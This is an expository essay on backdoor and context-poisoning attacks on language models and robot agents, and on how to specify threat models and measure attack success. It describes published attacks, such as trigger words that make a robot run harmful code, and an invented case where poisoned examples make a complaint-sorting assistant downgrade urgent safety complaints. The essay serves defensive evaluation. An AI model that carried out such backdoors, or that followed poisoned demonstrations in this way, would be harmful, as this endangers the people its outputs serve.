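Some robots run programs that a language model writes from a user's spoken or typed request and a few worked examples in its context. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, poison those examples. When the request contains a trigger word, such as "slowly", the model writes a program that looks correct but calls a function the attacker supplied. That function works normally until the robot's camera sees a certain object, then makes the robot do something harmful.

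The attack therefore has two triggers. The model reacts to the word because of a rule in its context, and the function reacts to the object because of a rule in the robot's software. The attacker needs to write demonstrations, get the function onto the robot (the paper suggests a routine update) and place an object where the robot will pass. An attacker who can install software on a robot could instead put the defect in a function that every program uses, and would not need the language model. Using the model helps hide the defect, because the function then runs only for certain requests.

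With GPT-3.5 as the model and half of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases on simulated household tasks, 83.3% on simulated manipulation and 87% to 93% on four image-reasoning tasks. The paper also reports a false success rate of 6.7% to 10.9% for requests without the trigger word. Subtracting one rate from the other would be a mistake, because the success rate counts harmful actions, while the false success rate counts programs that contain the planted call, whether or not anything harmful follows.

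In physical trials, a small laboratory vehicle failed in 90% to 100% of runs with the trigger object in view, but also in 20% to 25% of runs without it. A full-sized vehicle, in a closed test area, hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the object and in none without it. In the other two runs with the object, the camera did not recognise it. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so the trial shows that the attack can work on such a vehicle but gives only a rough idea of how often.

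Liu and colleagues also asked five Python developers to inspect 20 of the programs. None flagged a defect when the attacker's function was hidden, but with all the code in view they detected 65%, taking about 15 minutes per check on average. The model's output contained only an ordinary-looking call to that function, so the developers could not tell from the output alone whether the program was safe.

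### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A fixed string is the easiest target to score. Yan and colleagues searched for the inserted line of Python and counted the matches, so anyone who repeats the count will get the same number. The search doesn't test whether the line would run, and it would miss a reworded version. Other goals can be measured in a natural unit, such as time. One attack by Liu and colleagues aimed to slow down an image-editing agent, and average processing time rose from 3.08 to 12.32 seconds.

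Slant, tone and harmfulness have no such unit, so researchers often ask another language model to judge them. A judge makes two kinds of error. Let $\pi$ be the true share of answers that do what the attacker wants, $a$ the chance that the judge recognises such an answer and $b$ the chance that it wrongly accepts any other. The reported rate is

$$r = a\pi + b(1 - \pi)$$

Suppose $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$. If a backdoor raises the true share from 0% to 50%, the reported rate rises from 10% to 45%. Comparison with an honest model removes the constant error, but the 50-point effect still appears as 35 points. The comparison only works if the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the backdoor only made answers blunter, and the judge therefore mislabeled 20% of them as hostile instead of 10%, the reported rate would rise by ten points with no change in $\pi$.

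ChatGPT judged none of the honest model's 200 answers about Biden to be negative, so $b$ is probably below 1.5% for answers of that kind. These results don't put a similar limit on $a$. The attacker asked for a subtle slant, which a judge is most likely to miss, so the true effect may be larger than 44.5%. Using human judges would not obviously fix this, since Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to spot without consulting outside sources.

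Quality ratings have a related weakness. GPT-4 rated the backdoored model's answers about Biden 5.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the clean model's answers. Yan and colleagues think GPT-4 marked the answers down for bias, because the teacher model's rating fell by about as much when its prompt contained the attacker's instruction. If so, the same bias lowers the quality score and raises the success rate, so treating the two as separate measurements counts it twice.

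The judge in these experiments was also not independent of the attack. ChatGPT wrote the poisoned requests and the test requests, judged the sentiment of the answers and rated the training data for the defence, while another OpenAI model wrote the poisoned answers. If these models all fail to detect some form of slant, the attack could produce it, the filter could let it through and the judge could score it as neutral. To estimate $a$ and $b$ for the honest and the backdoored model, people with access to reference material could check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each.

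## How to specify a threat model for in-context attacks

An attack success rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the trigger and the honest system used for comparison, so a threat model should specify all four before testing begins. The specification below is an original synthesis, not a published standard, although many of its parts come from existing papers.

A written threat model can be short. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), which tests whether models reveal secrets placed in their system prompts, specifies its threat model in a few paragraphs. The defender owns an application and writes the system prompt but cannot change the weights. The attacker can send any messages, switch languages and react to refusals. The attack succeeds if the exact secret appears in a response, so nobody has to judge whether a partial leak counts. A reference model is hardly necessary,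 because a model that has never seen a long random string will almost never produce it.

A threat model for backdoors needs more detail, because the attacker may act months before the test and honest people may write most of the context. In an invented example, a heating company's assistant sorts customers' complaints into "urgent", which staff answer the same day, and "routine", which they answer within a month. Each context contains a system prompt, eight labelled example complaints, and the new complaint. Software picks the examples from a library of 400, to which outside repair firms contribute. With other prompts, the same model drafts replies and translates letters. An attacker wants the assistant to label urgent complaints about one boiler, the Arden, as routine, so that a safety defect goes unnoticed for longer.

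### Writers, control and knowledge

The specification has eight fields. The first should list the segments of the context and who writes each one, and include the software that assembles them. The heating company probably did not write the chat template that came with its model file. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among the GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a company could compare its own with a list of known ones. An unknown template would deserve a closer look, though a match would not prove the template safe.

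The entry for the attacker's control should specify how much the attacker controls and when. Zhao and colleagues let their attacker write the whole set of demonstrations, whereas a repair firm might supply 20 of the 400 examples in the library. The phrase "can write demonstrations" describes both attackers. The entry should also separate control before deployment from control during it, and specify when each ends. It also helps to list what the attacker cannot do, as Fogel and colleagues do for their template attacker.

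Knowledge of the prompt is a separate field from knowledge of the model, because an attacker who has every weight may not know what system prompt a customer will write next year. The entry could be the exact prompt, the task and its format, the task alone, or nothing. If the attacker can query the finished application, it is risky to assume the prompt will stay secret, since many models in the study above leaked their secrets. But a leak helps only an attacker who can still act on it. A repair firm could learn the system prompt and then submit better examples, while a provider who has already handed over the weights can't use the leak unless the company installs updates.

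### Trigger, target and scope

As before, $q$ is the test input and $c$ is the rest of the context. The trigger condition is a function $\mathcal{P}(c,q)$ that returns 1 when the trigger is present. The entry also specifies which segment holds the trigger and who puts it there, unlike the notation of Iwahana and colleagues. In the example, $\mathcal{P}(c,q)=1$ when the new complaint mentions the Arden, and the customer supplies the name. An Arden complaint among the demonstrations does not satisfy the condition.

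Somebody also has to be able to evaluate $\mathcal{P}$. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* distinguishes syntactic triggers, which depend on particular words, from semantic ones, which depend on meaning. A text search can find the word "Arden", but deciding whether a complaint is about a dangerous boiler takes a judge, who will make mistakes. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites one attack triggered by several strings spread over a conversation and another triggered by fine-tuning the model. The function $\mathcal{P}(c,q)$ can describe the strings, but fine-tuning is not in the context, so the specification would have to add the model's history.

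The entry should describe the range of triggers an attacker could use, not only the one a researcher tested. Zhang and colleagues report comparable results when they repeat their attack with "innate" and "recessive" in place of "dormant", so a defence that looks for "dormant" addresses only one example of the attack.

The entry for the target behaviour should describe it by its meaning, such as "gives an urgent complaint the lower priority", rather than by a label word. The scope is the set of tasks the attacker wants to affect, which may be one or all of them. The Arden attacker wants only the sorting to fail, because a garbled reply to an Arden owner would attract attention.

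### The honest comparison, the prompts and the defender

The reference for judging an attack is a model with honest weights and an honest context. If the provider is the attacker, the tester replaces the weights and keeps the context. If a repair firm is the attacker, the tester keeps the weights and replaces the firm's examples. Zhao and colleagues instead measure success by comparing the answer with the correct label, so a mistake the model would have made without the attack counts as a success for the attacker.

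An attack's effect is measured against an honest context, which can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the attacked assistant labels 70% of urgent Arden complaints routine. Deleting the firm's examples lowers the rate to 12%, and replacing them with 20 honest Arden examples lowers it to 6%. The attack's effect is 58 percentage points compared with deletion, which measures the firm's influence, and 64 compared with replacement, which measures the harm of its dishonesty. Either baseline is defensible if the specification names it.

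The entry for the prompts on which the tester measures success should list what varies (system prompt, format, label words, demonstrations, length of conversation), how the tester chose the variants, and how often people use each. It should also exclude prompts that don't work on the reference system.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, offers a useful checklist for specifying the defender. It records what each defender knows, which resources the defender can use (clean data, weights, extra models) and what the defender can do, such as altering inputs or retraining. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and another 33% during training. The review also describes a standard assumption that the defender has clean samples. For a prompted model, clean complaints are not enough, because if every test prompt draws on the poisoned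 library, the "clean" tests contain the attack. The defender's entry should therefore list which segments the defender can read and which it can replace, and state whether anyone keeps a record of the finished contexts.

### Four criteria

Let $M$ be the suspect system, including whatever the attacker planted in its weights, context or software. Let $R$ be the reference system, with honest versions of the same parts. For each task $T$, the tester varies the context $c$ over a stated set $\mathcal{C}_T$. The function $\tau$ makes the trigger condition true by changing only segments that the trigger's supplier writes. $B$ is the set of outputs that count as the target behaviour, and $S$ measures an output's quality, such as its accuracy on a sorting task.

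Activation requires the trigger to produce the target behaviour more often in the suspect system than in the reference system, by at least a margin $\alpha$:

$$\Pr_{q\sim T}\big[M(\tau(c,q)) \in B\big] - \Pr_{q\sim T}\big[R(\tau(c,q)) \in B\big] \;\geq\; \alpha$$

The test inputs exclude those for which the target behaviour is correct. In the example, they are urgent complaints only.

Normal behaviour without the trigger means that the suspect system does the target task about as well as the reference:

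$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim T}\, S\big(M(c,q)\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim T}\, S\big(R(c,q)\big) - \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{where } \mathcal{P}(c,q)=0$$

Normal behaviour on triggered inputs from other tasks means that the trigger does no special harm elsewhere. For every other task $T'$ in a stated list, with $c$ from $\mathcal{C}_{T'}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim T'}\, S\big(M(\tau(c,q))\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim T'}\, S\big(R(\tau(c,q))\big) - \varepsilon_2$$

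Preserved general ability means the same for other tasks without the trigger:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim T'}\, S\big(M(c,q)\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim T'}\, S\big(R(c,q)\big) - \varepsilon_3 \qquad \text{where } \mathcal{P}(c,q)=0$$

Three of these criteria adapt those of Kandpal and colleagues, and the one for triggered inputs from other tasks follows from the vision experiments of Abad and colleagues. The reference for comparison can be a clean context as well as a clean model, so the criteria also cover attacks that don't change the weights.

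An attack works and is hard to notice if it meets all four criteria. An attack that meets only the activation criterion can still cause harm at a company that never tests translation, so a study should report the four results separately. If the attacker wants every task to fail, the criterion for triggered inputs from other tasks no longer applies, and the activation criterion must hold on those tasks too.

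### One number for many prompts

The criteria apply to one context at a time, so a study has to combine the results across contexts. Suppose a tester writes ten prompts for the complaint assistant. The attack succeeds 100% of the time under eight of them and 10% under the other two. The table compares this attack with one that succeeds 82% of the time under every prompt.

| Summary | Eight prompts at 100%, two at 10% | Ten prompts at 82% |
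|---|---|---|
| Average success | 82% | 82% |
| Share of prompts with at least 90% success | 80% | 0% |
| Lowest success | 10% | 82% |
| Highest success | 100% | 82% |

The average rate estimates how many triggered complaints go wrong, if the tester weights each prompt by how often it is used. The share of prompts above a threshold suits a provider whose model goes to many companies that each use one prompt. Eight in ten of those companies would have a backdoor that nearly always works. The lowest rate tests the claim that a backdoor works however the user writes the prompt, and the uneven attack fails that test badly.

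"Worst case" is ambiguous here. For an attacker it is the lowest rate, 10%, but for a defender it is the highest, 100%, because the company may be using one of the eight prompts. A paper that reports only the attacker's worst case could make a dangerous backdoor look harmless.

The same question arises for repeated answers to one prompt. *MAGIC* (2026), which covers training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, contrasts two kinds of guarantee. One holds in expectation, so it allows some unsafe answers as long as safer ones offset them, while the other covers every answer the defending model could give. Both apply to an ideal equilibrium, which real training may only approach. The difference matters to the heating company because handling several gas leaks well does not make up for misfiling one.

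Subtracting one overall reference rate is enough to compute the average gain, but the other summaries need a reference rate for each prompt. Suppose the reference system gives the target output on 30% of triggered inputs under every prompt. The average gain is then $82 - 30 = 52$ points. The gain is 70 points under the eight strong prompts and −20 under the two weak ones, where the attack makes the target output rarer. If the reference rate is instead 35% under the eight prompts and 10% under the two, it still averages 30% and the average gain is still 52 points, but the lowest gain rises from −20 to zero.

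Small samples distort the extremes. If 5% of users write prompts that defeat the attack, ten randomly chosen prompts will include none of them 60% of the time. The tester needs 59 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Noise also pulls the lowest measured rate down. If the true rate were 90% under all ten prompts and the tester used 50 complaints for each, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 83%.

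### The assistant and two attackers

The maker of the Arden could pursue its aim through a dishonest model provider or through a repair firm that contributes to the library. The complaint and the attacker's desired result are the same in both cases, but most of the entries in the threat model differ.

| Field | Dishonest model provider | Contributor to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Segments and writers | The company writes the system prompt, staff and repair firms write the examples, customers write the complaints | The same, except that one repair firm is the attacker |
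| Control before and during deployment | All the weights until download, then nothing | Nothing before; 20 of the 400 examples during |
| Knowledge of the prompt | Expects buyers to sort complaints, but doesn't know the wording, labels or examples | Knows the labels and the format of the examples, and may learn the system prompt |
| Trigger condition | The new complaint names the Arden; a customer supplies the name | The same |
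| Target behaviour and scope | Lower priority for urgent complaints, under any labels; sorting only | "Routine" for urgent complaints; sorting only |
| Reference | The original public model in the same context | The same weights, with the firm's 20 examples deleted |
| Prompts for measuring success | Many system prompts, label words and sets of examples | The company's own system prompt, with the examples that the software picks for each complaint |
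| What the defender sees and may change | Can inspect and retrain the weights, but has not seen the training data | Can read, delete and add examples, and can record each finished context |

In the second case, the attack's success depends heavily on how the software picks examples. If it chose eight at random, a context would contain 0.4 of the firm's examples on average, and the attack would probably fail. Suppose instead that it picks the examples most similar to the new complaint, and that all 20 of the firm's examples concern the Arden but only three honest ones do. If those 23 are about equally similar to a new Arden complaint, around seven of the eight demonstrations will come from the firm. For complaints about other boilers, almost none will. The word "Arden" then both brings the rule into the context and activates it.

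A test with a fixed set of demonstrations would miss this. Checking the labels might miss it too, because the firm could submit only mild complaints, all correctly labelled "routine".

### Tests and defences for each attacker

The entries determine which checks are worth running. The table follows from the set-up and does not report an experiment.

| Test or defence | Against the provider | Against the contributor |
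|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original public model | Can expose the rule | May show nothing, since both models can follow the same poisoned examples |
| Reword the system prompt and labels | Shows whether the rule carries over to other prompts | Tells little about a company that keeps one prompt |
| Delete one contributor's examples | Leaves the rule in the weights | Removes the rule |
| Fine-tune on clean data | May weaken the rule | Leaves the rule in the library |
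| Add honest Arden examples | May weaken the rule | Competes directly with the firm's examples |
| Translate letters that name the Arden | Can reveal side effects of the tampering | Reveals nothing if translation doesn't use the library |

The contributor meets the two criteria about other tasks automatically, because the firm's examples never enter those contexts, so reporting that this attack "preserves general ability" would be true but uninformative. The same criteria are an obstacle for the provider, and a company that checks translation may notice the tampering even if it never suspects the boiler.

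Correctly labeled Arden examples, like the triggered demonstrations that Kandpal and colleagues tried, are the only measure in the table that might help in both cases, but choosing them requires knowing the trigger. The heating company could avoid that requirement by keeping several urgent and several routine examples for every product it sells. This is feasible with 30 boilers, but it wouldn't help against a trigger that isn't a product name.

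### How much to assume

A single general threat model could cover every attacker at once, including combinations that neither column of the specification covers, such as a provider whose backdoor stays dormant until a contributor's text arrives. But nobody could test it thoroughly, because the eight attacker positions described earlier make 28 pairs, even before counting the choices of trigger and prompt. Narrow threat models are testable, but a company that passes the tests for two of them may wrongly conclude that it is safe from the two attackers acting together. A reasonable compromise is to keep one form, fill it in separately for each plausible attacker, and add a joint version where two of them have a reason to cooperate. The heating company needs the joint version because the Arden's maker could pay both the provider and the repair firm.

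The strength of the attacker is a similar choice. A defence that survives an attacker who knows the exact prompt and the defence itself should also survive weaker ones. If it fails, the company learns much less, because the real provider may never have seen the prompt. Research has mostly made its tests too easy. The *SoK* review by Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test their defences against an attacker who knows about the defence, and that over 73% of defences are tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. When the reviewers tried defences on harder data, performance varied substantially. They did not impose one threat model on their own experiments because each defence came with its own assumptions, which shows how hard it is to compare defences when researchers choose their threat models separately.

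A sensible default for the heating company is to assume the strongest attacker within each column. That means assuming the repair firm knows the system prompt and how the software picks examples, because it could plausibly learn both. Giving it the weights as well would test a different attacker.

The tolerances $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ can also be strict or generous. Kandpal and colleagues allow no loss at all, while Abad and colleagues, in their vision study, require approximate equality but give no number. With zero tolerance, many attacks would fail to qualify by chance alone. If the suspect system is exactly as good as the one it is compared with, it will still score lower on about half of all tests, so it would pass five independent tests only about 3% of the time.

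If the tolerance is too generous, on the other hand, an attack that does obvious damage can count as stealthy. One way to choose the tolerance is by what the defender's own tests could detect. If the company tests two equally good systems on separate samples of 400 complaints, and both are about 90% accurate, the measured gap will stay within about four points 95% of the time. Four points is then a fair value for $\varepsilon_1$, because the company could not tell a smaller loss from noise. A company with a larger test set can detect smaller losses, so it should use a smaller value. Testing both systems on the same complaints usually makes smaller losses detectable too.

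### Formal games between attacker and defender

Researchers have also written threat models as games with exact rules, which lets them prove that a defence works or cannot work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a four-step game for functions that return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an honest function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
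2. The game draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and rarely differs from $f$ otherwise:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \leq \varepsilon$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

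The defender examines a particular input, as a company might after receiving a complaint. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier cryptographic work had built backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw $x^*$ first could pick the honest function that returns 1 on $x^*$, then a backdoored one that returns 1 somewhere else. In both cases the defender would see a function of the same kind and an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

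With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The best guaranteed chance is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. To achieve this, the defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, few enough that they probably contain no disagreement between $f$ and $f^*$. From the given function's answers on them, the defender learns a new function and uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the answer given. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs, and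 the proof limits the overall chance of failure to about 1.5%.

The bound is of little use to the Arden. If 1 in 2,000 of the assistant's inputs is an urgent Arden complaint and the backdoor always works, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1 in 2,000. The guarantee then requires a VC dimension far below 2,000, but large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions.

Limited computing power generally makes defence harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can hide the change by scrambling the function. Some simpler classes are easy to defend. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

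Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, come closer to prompted models. Their game separates the prompt from the context, and flags record whether the attacker can see the model, tamper with each round of training, alter the context or query the model. A function $\phi$ decides whether a result is acceptable for its prompt and context. If an honest system gives acceptable results with probability at least $p$, the attacker's advantage is

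$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1 - p)$$

This subtracts a baseline failure rate, much as the activation criterion does. If the honest system fails 10% of the time and the attacker can make it fail 60% of the time, the advantage is 50 points. The game also excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. A backdoor resembles a trivial win, since the attacker trains the model on triggered examples and then waits for the trigger. Villa and colleagues say what information the rule against trivial wins should use but give no general formula, so whether a given backdoor is excluded would depend on how someone specifies the rule.

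Neither game fits the heating company's problem without changes. In the game by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker has to change the function. A repair firm changes only part of the function's input, so under those rules there is no backdoor. Villa and colleagues allow tampering with the context, but their attacker writes either all of it or none, and if none, the context is empty. Their attacker also chooses the prompt, whereas the Arden attacker relies on honest customers to write the complaints.

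In a game for structured contexts, the honest segments would need to come from a stated distribution, and the attacker could write only certain other segments, up to a limit such as 20 examples. The game would compare the result with that of an honest context as well as an honest model. It would also need a separate $\varepsilon$ for each task. If translations made up one request in 1,000, an attacker could ruin all of them while raising a single pooled value by only 0.001.

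The assumption that the trigger is random also needs rethinking. The game could draw a boiler at random from the company's catalogue after the attacker chooses a method, which would test whether the method works for any product. But the Arden's maker cares about one boiler and will choose it, so a defence that wins against random boilers might still lose to the maker.

The defender could have more information than the original game provides. Christiano and colleagues call for versions of the game that tell the defender how the function was built, and note that the secret key used in their scrambled example would make its trigger easy to find. For a structured context, the natural counterpart is a record of who wrote each segment and when. With that record, the heating company could delete one firm's examples and check whether the answer to an Arden complaint changes, without understanding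 the model's weights.
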